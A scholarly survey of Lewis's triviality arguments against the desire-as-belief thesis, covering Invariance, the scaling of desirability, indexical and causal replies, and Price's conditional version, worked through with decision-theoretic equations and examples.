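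Suppose that, whatever the person learns, their credence in some fixed proposition X equals their credence in six given an even number. If they learn that the die landed on six, this conditional credence becomes 1, so they must become certain of X. If they learn that it did not land on six, the conditional credence becomes 0, and so must their credence in X. They must therefore be certain now that X is true if the die lands on six and false if it doesn't. So their credence in X must equal their credence in six, which is 1/6, not the required 1/3.

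In general, if P(X) = P(B | A) both before and after any update, then

P(X) = P(X | B)·P(B) + P(X | ¬B)·P(¬B) = 1·P(B) + 0·P(¬B) = P(B)

The proof assumes that the credence in a fixed proposition X equals P(B | A) through all updates. As long as A remains possible in both cases, learning B makes P(B | A) equal to 1, and learning not-B makes it 0. The credence in X is therefore 1 conditional on B and 0 conditional on not-B. This makes P(X), and so P(B | A), equal to P(B), which means that A has no bearing on B. The assumption can therefore hold only in trivial cases.

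Lewis later extended this to Jeffrey conditioning, using an argument much like the one he made against desire as belief two years afterwards. The credence in a fixed proposition changes as a linear function of the credence in the evidence, but P(B | A) is a quotient of two such functions. Both theses require the credence in a fixed proposition to always equal an average taken only over the cases in which A is true.

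The replies are parallel too. Lewis noted that his argument does not apply to a theory on which "if" can express different propositions for people with different credences, and Hájek and Pettit make the same point about "good". Others have tried to save Stalnaker's thesis by denying that conditionals are true or false, as expressivists do for moral claims. Russell and Hawthorne object that the proofs have no premise about truth, so this denial does not help unless it comes with different rules for credence or learning.

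For some agents, the thesis about desire is a special case of the thesis about conditionals. Suppose an agent gives every possible world a value of 1 or 0, and let G be the proposition that things are good, which is true in exactly the worlds with a value of 1. The value of A is then the probability of G given A, so V(A) = P(G | A). For this agent, the desire-as-belief thesis says that P(Å) always equals P(G | A). Å would therefore have to behave as Stalnaker thought "If A, then things are good" behaves, but the argument about the die shows that no fixed proposition can.

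## The disputed premise that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged

Lewis's short proof against the desire-as-belief thesis relies on Invariance, the premise that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Anti-Humeans have an obvious reason to distrust this premise, since they hold that what people want depends on what they believe to be good. If learning A can change those beliefs, it should also be able to change how much people want A.

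Lewis answered this objection in 1988. Learning A can change V(A) only by changing the value of some fully specific way for A to be true. Lewis agrees that this could happen if these cases specified only ordinary facts. Suppose a case settles whom the department hires, what Meane is like and how everyone gets on afterwards, but leaves open whether any of this is good. A voter who changes their mind about what is good will then value the case differently. But Lewis's cases are specific in every relevant respect, and for an anti-Humean, what is good is one of those respects. Each case therefore includes a hypothesis about what is good. In a passage that *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* quotes, Lewis says that "we just follow the built-in hypothesis", so the voter's own opinions about goodness make no further difference to the case's value.

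Lewis's example is a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. Lewis says he has to value this case highly. He does not believe that pain is good, so he gives the case almost no credence, but his disbelief does not affect how highly he values the case on the supposition that it is true.

Many people would say they still wouldn't want the pain. A Humean can agree, but someone who accepts the desire-as-belief thesis cannot. An agent who became certain that this case was actual would be certain that the pain was good, so the equation would give the pain a value of 1. If the example seems absurd, that counts against the thesis at least as much as against Invariance.

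Bradley and Stefánsson find two claims in Lewis's argument. The first is that a fully specific case settles every question about what is good, and the second is that these answers fix the value a rational agent gives the case. They call the general form of the second claim the Principal Moral Principle, according to which the value of A is i on the supposition that A would be good to degree i. They are willing to grant that there are propositions about goodness and that the principle is true, but they deny that Invariance follows.

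### Good news and the neutral point

Their main argument comes from Jeffrey's own theory. Let T be a tautology, a proposition that is true in every possible world. Since either A or not-A must be true, the averaging rule gives

V(T) = V(A)·P(A) + V(¬A)·P(¬A)

Jeffrey set V(T) at zero. This suits the idea that V measures news value, because it is no news that a tautology is true. Propositions that would be good news then have positive values, and those that would be bad news have negative ones. As the agent becomes more confident of A, the second term in the formula shrinks and V(A) gets closer to V(T). Once the agent is certain of A, V(A) equals V(T), which is zero. If A was good news before, its value has fallen, so Invariance is false.

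Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate this with the news that you will survive the day. If you are already almost certain of it, hearing that you will survive is hardly exciting, but hearing that you won't would be devastating. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that surviving is 100 units better than dying and you are 99 per cent confident of surviving. With T at zero, the value of surviving is 1 and the value of dying is −99, since 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0. Once the day is over and you are certain you have survived, the value of surviving is 0.

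Jeffrey thought the idea was old. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates says people desire only what they do not already have. Economists often measure how much someone wants a thing by what they would give up to get it, and nobody would give up anything to make something true when they already know it is. But this test measures only what a thing would add to the person's present situation. The owner of a house would pay nothing to acquire it but might refuse a large sum to part with it, and we would not normally say that buying the house made the owner stop valuing it.

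Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) had already made a broader case against Invariance, arguing that the premise is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory, fails on the most common interpretations of desirability, and conflicts with how people do and should think about the desirability of one thing given another. Stefánsson also notes that Jeffrey himself, and the causal decision theorist James Joyce, accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. It would be surprising if Jeffrey had missed so direct a contradiction in his own theory, and the choice of scale explains how he could accept the thesis.

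### Fixed values and a moving zero

Suppose that each possible world w has a value v(w), and that this number never changes as the agent learns things. The value of A is then the average of v(w) over the worlds in which A is true. After the agent learns A,

V_A(A) = Σ v(w)·P_A(w | A) = Σ v(w)·P(w | A) = V(A)

The middle step holds because conditionalizing on A a second time changes nothing. On this scale, Invariance follows from averaging alone, without any premise about goodness.

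Now suppose instead that the agent resets the zero after every update, so that T always has a value of 0. The value of A on this scale, which we can write N(A), is the old value minus the value of T:

N(A) = V(A) − V(T)

After the agent learns A, every world that remains possible is one in which A is true. The value of T on the fixed scale has therefore moved to V(A), and

N_A(A) = V(A) − V(A) = 0

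In the survival example, the fixed scale gives surviving a value of 100 both before and after the news. T starts at 99 and moves up to 100. On the other scale, T stays at 0 and surviving goes from 1 to 0. The agent's outlook is the same in both descriptions, and in both of them surviving is 100 units better than dying. (Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity, called *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the agent's situation.)

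In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz makes this point in reply to Stefánsson. One can hold fixed the values of worlds or the value of the tautology, but not both. Schwarz thinks asking which is correct is as pointless as asking whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He credits the observation to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977), which he thinks people no longer read.

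The two scales suit different purposes. Schwarz borrows an example from Bradley in which A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you. If you already know that B is true, you should be willing to pay $5 for A. The resetting scale gives this answer because it subtracts the value of B from the value of having both. The fixed scale gives A a value of $10 given B, which is the value of having both. This is a strange price for A, but a reasonable measure of how happy you would be to learn that A is true as well. Schwarz recommends the fixed scale, mainly because switching scales halfway through an argument is confusing.

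### Why resetting the zero does not save the equation

As Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say, the simple thesis forces a particular zero and unit on the value function. An anti-Humean who holds that thesis therefore can't escape Lewis's proof by treating the choice of zero as a convention and adopting the other one.

On that scale, the value of T has to move. Campbell derives its value from the thesis itself. Let G again be the proposition that things are good. A rational agent is certain that it would be good for G to be true and that it would not be good for G to be false, so the equation gives V(G) = 1 and V(¬G) = 0. Averaging then gives

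V(T) = 1·P(G) + 0·P(¬G) = P(G)

The value of the tautology is therefore the agent's confidence that things are good, and this goes up and down with the evidence.

The thesis conflicts with a constant V(T) even without Campbell's assumptions about G. Suppose that V(T) always equals some number c, zero or not. If the voter learns that the department has hired Meane and that this was good, the voter becomes certain of both A and Å. Certainty of A gives V(A) = V(T) = c, and the equation with certainty of Å gives V(A) = 1, so c must be 1. If the voter instead learns that the department has hired Meane and that this was not good, V(A) still equals c, but the equation now requires V(A) = 0. Since c cannot be both 1 and 0, the thesis is inconsistent with Jeffrey's convention for any agent who thinks that A might or might not be good.

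This argument assumes only averaging, conditionalization, a constant value for T and a fixed proposition Å, so it does not need Invariance. Allowing more levels of goodness does not remove the contradiction, because learning that A is true and good to degree i would require c to equal i, whatever i was. Lewis's proof therefore works on the scale where Invariance is true, and the equation is still contradictory on the scale where Invariance is false. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid the contradiction by denying that propositions about goodness have fixed contents, and their defence of a revised thesis depends more on this denial than on the failure of Invariance.

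Someone who believes in objective value may have a different complaint about the resetting scale. Whether surviving the day would be good does not seem to depend on how likely it is, yet on this scale its value does. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers depend on probability. The ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay the same while the numbers representing it shift, and they think that value, like length or temperature, is fundamentally comparative. An objectivist who insists that the numbers are basic would need to explain where they come from and how anyone measures them. This is a fair reply on behalf of objective value, but it makes the desire-as-belief equation look less natural, since the equation depends on those numbers.

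### Possibilities that evaluate themselves

Bradley and Stefánsson also think that Lewis's own argument for Invariance requires peculiar, self-referential propositions. If a case is to settle everything relevant to its value, they argue, it must settle whether hiring Meane would be good, whether it would be good for that to be good, and so on, up to whether the case itself would be good. There would have to be a proposition, which they call MAX, saying that A is true, B is false, A would be good, and it would be good if MAX were true. Such self-reference has caused trouble elsewhere in philosophy, and they see no reason for an anti-Humean to accept it. One can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good if rain were good.

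The objection succeeds if Lewis needs every proposition to have a halo, as his statement of the thesis says. But Invariance doesn't require that. Suppose each possibility has a factual part, which settles all the ordinary facts, and an evaluative part, which settles which combinations of ordinary facts would be good. Suppose also that the whole possibility has a value of 1 if its factual part is good according to its evaluative part, and 0 otherwise. No possibility has to evaluate itself, since the evaluative parts are only about ordinary facts. Each possibility still has a fixed value, and Invariance follows by averaging as before.

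An anti-Humean could reject this way of assigning values by saying that the evaluative part of a possibility can make it better or worse in its own right. Bradley and List suggest something like this with the example of a decathlon. The factual part is how well an athlete does in each event, and the evaluative part is how much each event contributes to being a good athlete. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more. If they learn that they will do well in the 100 metres, they may instead prefer worlds in which the 100 metres counts for more. Bradley and List conclude that people's evaluations of worlds can vary with their beliefs about what is likely to happen.

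The example can be explained without any such variation. Suppose that the athlete will do well in exactly one of the two events and that just one of them counts. Of the four possibilities, the athlete gives a value of 1 to the two in which the event they do well in is the one that counts, and 0 to the other two. If the athlete is 80 per cent confident of doing well in the high jump, whichever event counts, then the proposition that the high jump counts has a value of 0.8. If this confidence drops to 10 per cent, the value drops to 0.1. The four possibilities keep their values, and only their probabilities change. The voter lost enthusiasm for Meane after the referee's letter in the same way.

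### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List have a more useful contribution in the model behind this example, which shows that the equation and Invariance can both hold if one restricts them enough. Each possible world is a pair consisting of a factual state and an evaluative state. A purely factual proposition rules out some factual states and no evaluative ones, and a purely evaluative proposition does the reverse. The agent's credence in a world is the product of two separate credences:

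P(factual state and evaluative state) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state)

It follows that learning a purely factual proposition A never changes the agent's credence in a purely evaluative proposition Å, so P(Å | A) = P(Å), which is Independence. Bradley and List define a value for each purely factual proposition as the agent's credence in its halo. The equation then holds by stipulation, Invariance follows from Independence, and both still hold after any purely factual evidence. Purely evaluative evidence would not change the product either.

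On some theories of ethics, the facts determine what is good, so not every pairing of a factual state with an evaluative state is really possible. Bradley and List reply that people do not know which ethical theory is correct, so for all they know, several evaluative states are compatible with the same facts. They claim only that facts and values can be separated in this way for some non-trivial agents, not that they always can be.

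The model leaves out mixed evidence like the colleague's remarks about Meane, which would destroy the product form. Bradley and List think this is harmless, because someone who learns that A and goodness are correlated should expect learning A to affect their desire for it. In their view, Lewis's argument is valid only when there are such correlations, which is when Invariance is implausible. But on the fixed scale, Invariance holds with or without such correlations, so correlations cannot refute it unless the values of whole worlds also change.

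Averaging is also a problem for the model. Bradley and List stipulate the value of each factual proposition but do not show that these values obey Jeffrey's rule. Suppose three factual possibilities remain: the department hires a harmless Meane, a quarrelsome Meane, or Neiss. The voter is 90 per cent confident that hiring a harmless Meane would be good and 30 per cent confident that hiring a quarrelsome one would be. In the model, no factual evidence can change these credences. Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and suppose the equation also holds for A.

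If the voter learns that the department has hired a harmless Meane, V(A) is 0.9, so P(Å) must be 0.9. If the voter learns only that it has not hired a quarrelsome Meane, the harmless Meane and Neiss remain possible. V(A) is again 0.9, because a harmless Meane is now the only way for A to be true. P(Å) must therefore average 0.9 over these two possibilities, and since it is 0.9 given the harmless Meane, it must also be 0.9 given Neiss. But if the voter had instead learned only that the department had not hired a harmless Meane, the same reasoning would require P(Å) to be 0.3 given Neiss. It cannot be both 0.9 and 0.3, so the equation fails for A even when all the evidence is factual.

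This supports Bradley and List's preference for a thesis about fully specific descriptions of the facts. That thesis is consistent with averaging, and it partly helps the anti-Humean because the voter's beliefs about goodness determine the 0.9 and the 0.3. But the value of 0.72 for Meane's appointment is an average of several credences about goodness, not the voter's credence in any one fixed proposition.

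Another problem with the model is that facts can never be evidence about what is good. Learning that a wise and reliable adviser has recommended something cannot raise the agent's confidence that it would be good, because that would require a correlation between a factual and an evaluative proposition. The model also excludes people whose experience of living alone for a year changes their minds about the value of solitude. An agent who only ever learned facts would keep the same evaluative credences for life, and these would be hard to distinguish from the fixed tastes a Humean would attribute to that agent.

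### Relative and absolute value

Ruth Weintraub and S. Daskal object to an earlier step in Lewis's argument, the equation itself. Campbell lists both among the critics who think that the equation was never a plausible version of anti-Humeanism and that better versions are safe from Lewis's argument. According to Campbell, Weintraub thought the stakes were high because, in her view, the argument "entails subjectivism about ethics". Her reply, *Desire as belief, Lewis notwithstanding*, appeared in 2007, and Daskal's followed in 2010.

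Bradley and Stefánsson connect both replies with the worry that goodness should not depend on probability. News value is relative, because it compares A with what the agent already expects, and a belief that A is good is not normally such a comparison. The person who is almost certain to survive the day can be as convinced as anyone that surviving is good, even though the news would be worth only 1 unit out of a possible 100. If "desire" in the equation means news value, an anti-Humean has good reason to reject the equation before Lewis's proof begins. It would make more sense to connect beliefs about goodness with an absolute value, which does not fall merely because the agent has come to expect A.

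This is a good objection to an equation about news value, but Lewis did not need that interpretation. If absolute value is an average of fixed values over the ways for A to be true, learning A cannot change A's absolute value. Absolute value then satisfies Invariance, and equating it with the credence in a fixed proposition Å leads to Lewis's contradiction again. An anti-Humean who prefers absolute value must therefore either limit the equation to fully specific outcomes or change its other side, for example by replacing the credence that A is good with an estimate of how good A would be.

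## Letting the meaning of good vary, or measuring desire causally

Both of Lewis's proofs hold the proposition Å fixed while the agent's credences change. Hájek and Pettit accept the proofs but think an anti-Humean can let Å change too. *Indexical* words, such as "I" and "here", refer to different things depending on who is speaking and where. If "good" is also indexical, then the proposition a voter believes when they think "it would be good to hire Meane" may depend on their state of mind, and may change when they learn something.

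The original thesis chose Å first and then required the equation to hold for every agent. Hájek and Pettit reverse the order:

For every rational agent's credence function P and value function V, and for every proposition A, there is a proposition Å such that V(A) = P(Å).

The original thesis requires a single meaning of "good" on which an agent's desires match their beliefs about what is good, whatever their credences. The new thesis requires only that there be some such meaning for each set of credences, so the meaning can differ from one set to another.

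After the remark that turning Meane down would be a mistake, the voter's credence in Å had risen to 2/3, while V(A) was still 1/2. The new thesis allows this, because V(A) no longer has to match the credence in the old Å. It can match the credence in some other proposition that the voter believes to degree 1/2. The 1988 proof fails for the same reason, because its straight line plotted the voter's credence in one fixed proposition. Hájek and Pettit add that in the later results, including those about all-or-nothing belief, Å is also fixed before the state of mind is specified, so none of them applies.

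### Whether the victory is too easy

Lewis anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". If one may pick a new Å for each state of mind, almost any agent will satisfy the equation, since it requires only some proposition with the right credence. After the colleague's remark, for example, Å could be the proposition that a certain fair coin will land heads. Lewis says we have no reason to call such a proposition the proposition that A is objectively good.

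Hájek and Pettit answer in Lewis's own words that "a trivial truth is still a truth". The original question was whether beliefs and desires are necessarily connected, and it did not mention objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit also doubt that the task is entirely trivial. If the voter distinguishes only the three combinations that the remark left open, each with credence 1/3, then every proposition has a credence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none can match a value of 1/2. One could avoid this problem by restricting the thesis to agents whose credences take every value between 0 and 1.

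The coin example still raises a serious problem. The new thesis allows Å to depend on the agent's values as well as credences. A voter who enjoys quarrels can therefore share all of the first voter's credences, want different things, and satisfy the equation with a different Å. But Humeans already hold that people with the same credences can want different things. To be worth defending, the thesis needs some independent account of which proposition Å is. Hájek and Pettit agree that whether the thesis is substantive is a further question, and they look for an answer in existing ethical theories.

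### Theories that fit the proposal

One candidate is what G. E. Moore called subjectivism, the theory that someone who calls a thing good expresses the belief that they approve of it. James Dreier's more recent version replaces approval with the relevant standards, which may be the speaker's own. Expressivists think that calling a thing good expresses approval rather than reporting anything. Hájek and Pettit argue that this view still ends up close to subjectivism, since people would normally express approval in this way only when they believed that they approved.

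The anti-Humean has more options with the word "right" than with "good". Consequentialists hold that the right option is the one that promotes the most good. They can take goodness to be the same for everyone, say happiness, and still let rightness depend on the agent's credences by defining the right option as the one with the most expected goodness given those credences. They could also define rightness using the agent's own opinion of what is good, but most people think that agents can be wrong about what is good and therefore about what is right.

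A non-consequentialist might forbid a violent act even if it would prevent more violence by others. But nobody can be sure that an act will be harmless, so such a theory also has to include the agent's expectations. The clearest parallel is the word "rational", which decision theorists apply to an option if it has the highest expected utility according to the person's own credences and values. Hájek and Pettit suggest that Hume need not have objected to a link between such beliefs and desires. He wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on them.

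These theories let Å vary, but they don't guarantee that the credence in Å will equal the value of A. The voter valued Meane's appointment at 0.72 and Neiss's at 0.65. If the right option is the one with the most expected goodness by the voter's own estimate, a voter who knows what they believe and value will be certain that hiring Meane is right, so their credence will be 1 rather than 0.72. Similarly, someone can be certain that they approve of something they want only moderately. The theories avoid the triviality proofs, and Hájek and Pettit claim little more than that for them, but the equation still needs a further argument.

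Indexical theories also have trouble explaining disagreement. Bas van Fraassen proposed that what "if" means depends on the speaker's credences, and Lewis objected that people could then neither disagree about a conditional nor change their minds about it. The same objection applies to "good". If the voter says hiring Meane would be good and a colleague denies it, each is reporting their own attitude, and both reports can be true.

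Hájek and Pettit, who took their idea partly from van Fraassen, reply that people may assume their minds work alike. A difference in attitude is then a sign that somebody has gone wrong, perhaps through bad information, which gives them a reason to talk it over. This is convincing when two people value the same outcomes and differ only in their credences. It is less convincing for the first voter and the one who enjoys quarrels, because once they know their tastes differ, they have no reason to treat a difference in what they call good as a sign of a mistake.

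Russell and Hawthorne raise a different difficulty, that people may not know their own state of mind. Suppose someone is looking at a painting that is either a real Rembrandt, with a value of 15, or an excellent forgery, with a value of 5. The viewer would recognize a real Rembrandt, but when looking at a forgery gives the two possibilities equal credence. The painting is a forgery, so the viewer values the situation at 10. But a viewer who learned that their valuation was 10 could work out that the painting was a forgery, because they would have valued a real Rembrandt at 15. Their valuation would then drop to 5.

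The example refutes the principle that someone who learns how valuable a thing is, relative to their present state, should value it to that degree. Hájek and Pettit's equation does not imply that principle, since Å can change when the viewer learns something. But Russell and Hawthorne also ask why an old valuation should constrain a new one at all, and it is hard to see why it should. Much of the appeal of tying desires to beliefs about goodness came from the idea that learning what is good should guide what one wants.

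### Measuring desire by what an act would cause

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an anti-Humean could keep Å fixed and change the measure of desire. Jeffrey's V measures how good the news that A is true would be, but good news is not always worth bringing about. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is good news because it indicates that the million is there, but it does not put the million there. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more, so causal decision theorists recommend taking both.

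Lewis kept desirability apart from choice, so on his view taking one box is the more desirable act, but taking both is the one to choose. Byrne and Hájek object to this separation, as Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. It does seem odd that someone could desire an act, all things considered, be fully able to do it, and yet be rational to do the opposite. But Williams points out that someone who woke up the next day having forgotten their choice would probably hope they had taken one box.

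The two measures differ only in their weights. If v(w) is the value of a possible world w, then

V(A) = Σ P(w | A)·v(w)

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w)·v(w)

Here Pᴬ(w) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that A *were* true. Williams illustrates how this differs from the conditional credence P(w | A) with the assassination of President Kennedy. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did. But if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. P(w | A) corresponds to the first kind of supposition and Pᴬ(w) to the second. *Supposition and Choice* treats the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory as a disagreement about which way of revising beliefs to use in this formula.

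Lewis's short proof fails at Invariance when U replaces V, because learning A can change U(A). Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone in Newcomb's problem thinks it 50 per cent likely that the opaque box contains the million. In dollars, U for taking that box alone is 500,000. If they then learn that they have taken it alone, they become 99 per cent confident of the million, and U rises to 990,000. V was 990,000 all along, because it is calculated with the act taken as evidence. With U, the proof therefore no longer shows that P(Å | A) must equal P(Å). This removes one argument against equating desire with belief, but does not show that the equation is true.

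### Rebuilding the proof

Williams thinks the relief is temporary. Lewis had the agent learn A, which replaces P with P(· | A). Williams instead considers an agent whose credences are Pᴬ. Supposing A twice is no different from supposing it once, so U(A) is the same for this agent as for the original one. If a rational agent could have these credences, the equation must hold for both agents, and so

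Pᴬ(Å) = U(A) = P(Å)

This is a causal counterpart of Independence. Whether it leads to a contradiction depends on how one defines Pᴬ, and causal decision theorists have several definitions.

One of them uses objective chances, so that Pᴬ(X) is the agent's expectation of the chance of X given A. For an agent who knows all the chances, the result above becomes Ch(Å | A) = Ch(Å), where Ch is the chance function. Suppose the actual chances conditional on "A or Å" could have been the unconditional chances. As in Lewis's proof, the chance of Å would then be higher, but the chance of Å given A would be the same, so the equation could not hold in both cases.

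An anti-Humean might reply that claims about goodness have no chances, or only chances of 0 and 1. But suppose the agent values a good outcome at 1 and a bad one at 0, and knows that hiring Meane has an even chance of turning out well. Then U(A) is 1/2, and the equation itself requires the chance of Å to be 1/2.

Another definition uses *dependency hypotheses*, which are rival accounts of how outcomes depend on what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, there is one hypothesis on which the opaque box is full and one on which it is empty. The agent works out the conditional credence within each hypothesis and then averages:

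Pᴬ(X) = P(K₁)·P(X | A ∧ K₁) + P(K₂)·P(X | A ∧ K₂) + …

If the agent is certain of one hypothesis, this reduces to P(X | A), so causal and evidential value are the same and Lewis's original proof applies. That proof needs an agent who is still unsure about Å after settling on a hypothesis, so this version of Williams's proof depends on hypotheses that leave the outcome of A partly to chance. If every hypothesis settled whether hiring Meane would turn out well, Å could be the proposition that one of the favourable hypotheses is true, and P(Å) would equal U(A) whatever the agent learned.

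### The version that escapes

A third definition uses *imaging*. To suppose that A were true, the agent moves the credence of each world in which A is false to the most similar world in which A is true. On Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "If A were true, X would be true" is true in a world just when X is true in the most similar world in which A is true. The agent's credence in X after imaging on A, Pᴬ(X), therefore equals their credence in that conditional. Let Å be the conditional "If A were true, things would be good". For an agent who values good worlds at 1 and all others at 0, U(A) always equals P(Å). Williams shows that the counterpart of Independence also holds automatically, because supposing A and then asking what would be the case if A were true gives the same result as just supposing A.

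Before the colleague's remark, the four combinations of whether the department hires Meane and whether he is a good appointment each have credence 1/4. Imaging moves the credence of each combination in which the department turns him down to the matching one in which it hires him, so U(A) = P(Å) = 1/2. The remark that turning him down would be a mistake leaves three combinations, each with credence 1/3. Imaging moves the 1/3 from the one in which the department wrongly turns him down to the one in which it rightly hires him, so U(A) rises to 2/3. P(Å) also rises to 2/3, so the causal equation still holds, although the remark broke the evidential one.

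Williams accepts that this version is consistent but thinks imaging is a bad guide to action. Suppose the devil offers someone a game in which they flip a fair coin a billion times. If every flip lands heads, they go to hell. Otherwise they get two Smarties. If they refuse to play, they get one. The chance of hell is tiny, but hell is so bad that nobody should take the risk for an extra sweet. Yet on some theories of conditionals, including Lewis's and one that Williams has defended, "If someone flipped the coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time" is true when nobody flips it. A person who is certain of this conditional and uses imaging will give hell no weight and will play. Williams also cites cases from Hawthorne in which someone can be certain of a conditional although the chance of its consequent, given its antecedent, is only 1/3. Imaging could then recommend a game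 that the player is more likely than not to regret.

A defender of imaging can reject these theories of conditionals and require the credence in a conditional to match the expected chance. Williams replies that if the match must hold in every case, it leads to triviality proofs like the one about "if" and conditional credence, and if it can fail in some cases, the decision theory will give bad advice in those cases. The defender could accept a few strange cases, since any theory of conditionals has some, but would then be relying on a theory of action that fails just where the equation needs it. Lewis and James Joyce both favoured a more general form of imaging, which does not yield the equation anyway. In their version, the credence in a world can be spread over several similar worlds, and Pᴬ(X) can then be higher than the credence in the conditional.

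Williams would rather question whether a rational agent can learn just any proposition. An agent may be unable to learn a plain fact such as A without changing some opinion about what is good. He also reports Andrew McGonigal's suggestion that people whose belief about the good has stopped motivating them no longer have the same concept of "good", even if the word still picks out the same proposition. This suggestion is related to the indexical proposal that keeps Å fixed.

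### Campbell's disguised conditional credence

Campbell tries to save the equation without changing either side of it. He grants Invariance and Jeffrey's V, and objects to the way Lewis distributes credence over A and Å. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. His calculation of the value of a tautology, with H in place of G, gives V(T) = P(H). But V(T) is also the average of V(A) and V(¬A), so

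P(H) = V(A)·P(A) + V(¬A)·P(¬A)

Now let the agent conditionalize on A. P(A) becomes 1, P(¬A) becomes 0, and Invariance keeps V(A) the same. The left-hand side becomes P(H | A), so V(A) = P(H | A). Since the thesis says that V(A) = P(Å), it follows that

P(Å) = P(H | A)

Campbell concludes that the credence in Å is really a credence conditional on A. Conditionalizing on A again makes no difference, so P(Å | A) always equals P(Å). Lewis's proof needs cases in which the two differ. In Campbell's view, Lewis therefore begged the question by assuming a distribution of credences that the thesis rules out.

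The steps are valid, but the conclusion threatens the thesis. The conclusion requires a fixed proposition, Å, whose credence equals P(H | A) however the agent's credences change, and Lewis's *Probabilities of Conditionals II* denies that one can exist, except in trivial cases. By the same steps as in the die example, the voter's present credence in Å would have to equal P(H). The same reasoning applies to hiring Neiss, so the voter would have to value both appointments at P(H) and could not value one at 0.72 and the other at 0.65.

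Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from Lewis's, and that Lewis's results about conditionals are controversial. He thinks the first of those results, from 1976, is definitely mistaken, but leaves his reasons for another occasion. The first answer does little to help an anti-Humean, because a thesis is still false if a different argument reduces it to absurdity. To support the second, Campbell would need to identify a faulty step in the proof, which uses little more than conditionalization and the assumption that Å is a fixed proposition.

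Lewis's diagram doesn't assume much more than that either. Any two propositions divide the possibilities into four combinations, some of which may be empty. If Å is a proposition, the voter must spread their credence over the four, and learning "A or Å" has the effect that Lewis described unless the case is trivial. To avoid this, Campbell would have to say that Å is not a proposition. The anti-Humean could then drop Å and keep V(A) = P(H | A), which is consistent with everything in Jeffrey's theory.

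Lewis accepted a very similar equation as a coherent form of anti-Humeanism, but in his version all rational agents share the same standard of goodness. Campbell says his own version differs, because he takes Lewis to have meant Å, and with it H, to vary from one agent to another. Two rational people with the same credences could then want different things. Letting Å vary in this way would not rescue it, since the proofs concern a single person who learns something. It also brings back the worry that the victory is too easy, because a Humean can use the same equation to describe anyone who finds some worlds satisfactory and the rest unsatisfactory, with H as the proposition that the world is one of those the person finds satisfactory.

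## Desire as conditional belief and as expected goodness

Lewis's short proof extracts two equations from the desire-as-belief thesis, V(A) = P(Å) and V(A) = P(Å | A), and shows that they cannot both stay true as the agent learns things. An anti-Humean could respond by giving up the unconditional one. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Defending desire-as-belief*, published in 1989, offered the conditional equation as a thesis in its own right:

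V(A) = P(Å | A)

On this proposal, the voter supposes that the department hires Meane, asks how likely it is that this is good, and should want the appointment to that degree. When the colleague remarked that turning Meane down would be a mistake, P(Å) rose from 1/2 to 2/3, but V(A) and P(Å | A) both stayed at 1/2. Lewis's equation therefore fails after the remark, while Price's still holds. Price's equation also holds after the colleague's other remarks, because V(A) and P(Å | A) change by the same amount in every case.

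Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, connects this proposal with Leonard Savage's older version of decision theory, which separates acts from the states of the world that determine how they turn out and gives probabilities only to the states. Suppose the voter gives probability 0.3 to the state in which each appointment would be good, 0.4 to the state in which only Meane's would be, 0.2 to the state in which only Neiss's would be and 0.1 to the state in which neither would be. If a good outcome is worth 1 and any other outcome 0, the expected utility of hiring Meane is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is also the voter's credence that hiring him would be good, so Lewis's original equation holds, and it will still hold whatever the voter learns about the states.

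But it holds only because the voter has no credence in "the department hires Meane", and so can never learn that the department either hired him or should have. Savage always calculates the utility of an act on the assumption that someone performs it. Nissan-Rozen thinks Price's equation brings the same assumption into Jeffrey's theory, where people can also have credences about what they and others will do.

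### A single standard of goodness

Lewis discussed Price's proposal in 1996. As Campbell reports, he argued that it is a disguised form of a simpler thesis:

V(A) = P(G | A)

G is the single proposition that things are good. The two theses are equivalent. By Price's equation, the value of a possible world w is the agent's credence in the halo of w, given w. The halo is a proposition, so it is either true or false in w, and that credence, and therefore the value of w, must be 1 or 0. If G is the set of worlds with a value of 1, averaging over the worlds in A gives V(A) = P(G | A). Conversely, Price's equation follows from this one if G is used as the halo of every proposition.

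A single test, which each world passes or fails, has replaced the separate halos for hiring Meane, hiring Neiss and everything else. If the halos are the same for all rational agents, so is the test. Lewis called this thesis *desire by necessity*. It implies that V(G) = 1, so every rational agent wants G to the maximum degree, whatever else the agent believes.

Unlike the original thesis, desire by necessity is consistent. To prove it, take any proposition G and any credence function P, and define V(A) as P(G | A) for every A with some probability. If exactly one of S₁, S₂ and so on must be true, then

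P(G | A) = P(S₁ | A)·P(G | A ∧ S₁) + P(S₂ | A)·P(G | A ∧ S₂) + …

This is the law of total probability, which every credence function obeys. If we write V for each conditional credence in G, it becomes Jeffrey's averaging rule.

The equation also holds after every update. Once the agent learns E, the credence in G given A is P(G | A ∧ E), which was the value of A ∧ E before the update. This is the right value for A now, because A can only come true together with E. Jeffrey conditioning also produces a credence function, so the law of total probability still applies. Under either kind of update, each world in G keeps its value of 1 and every other world its value of 0. Invariance holds because supposing A twice is the same as supposing it once. Independence doesn't follow, because nothing requires V(A) to equal an unconditional credence, so the agent can be unsure about almost everything and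 still have preferences.

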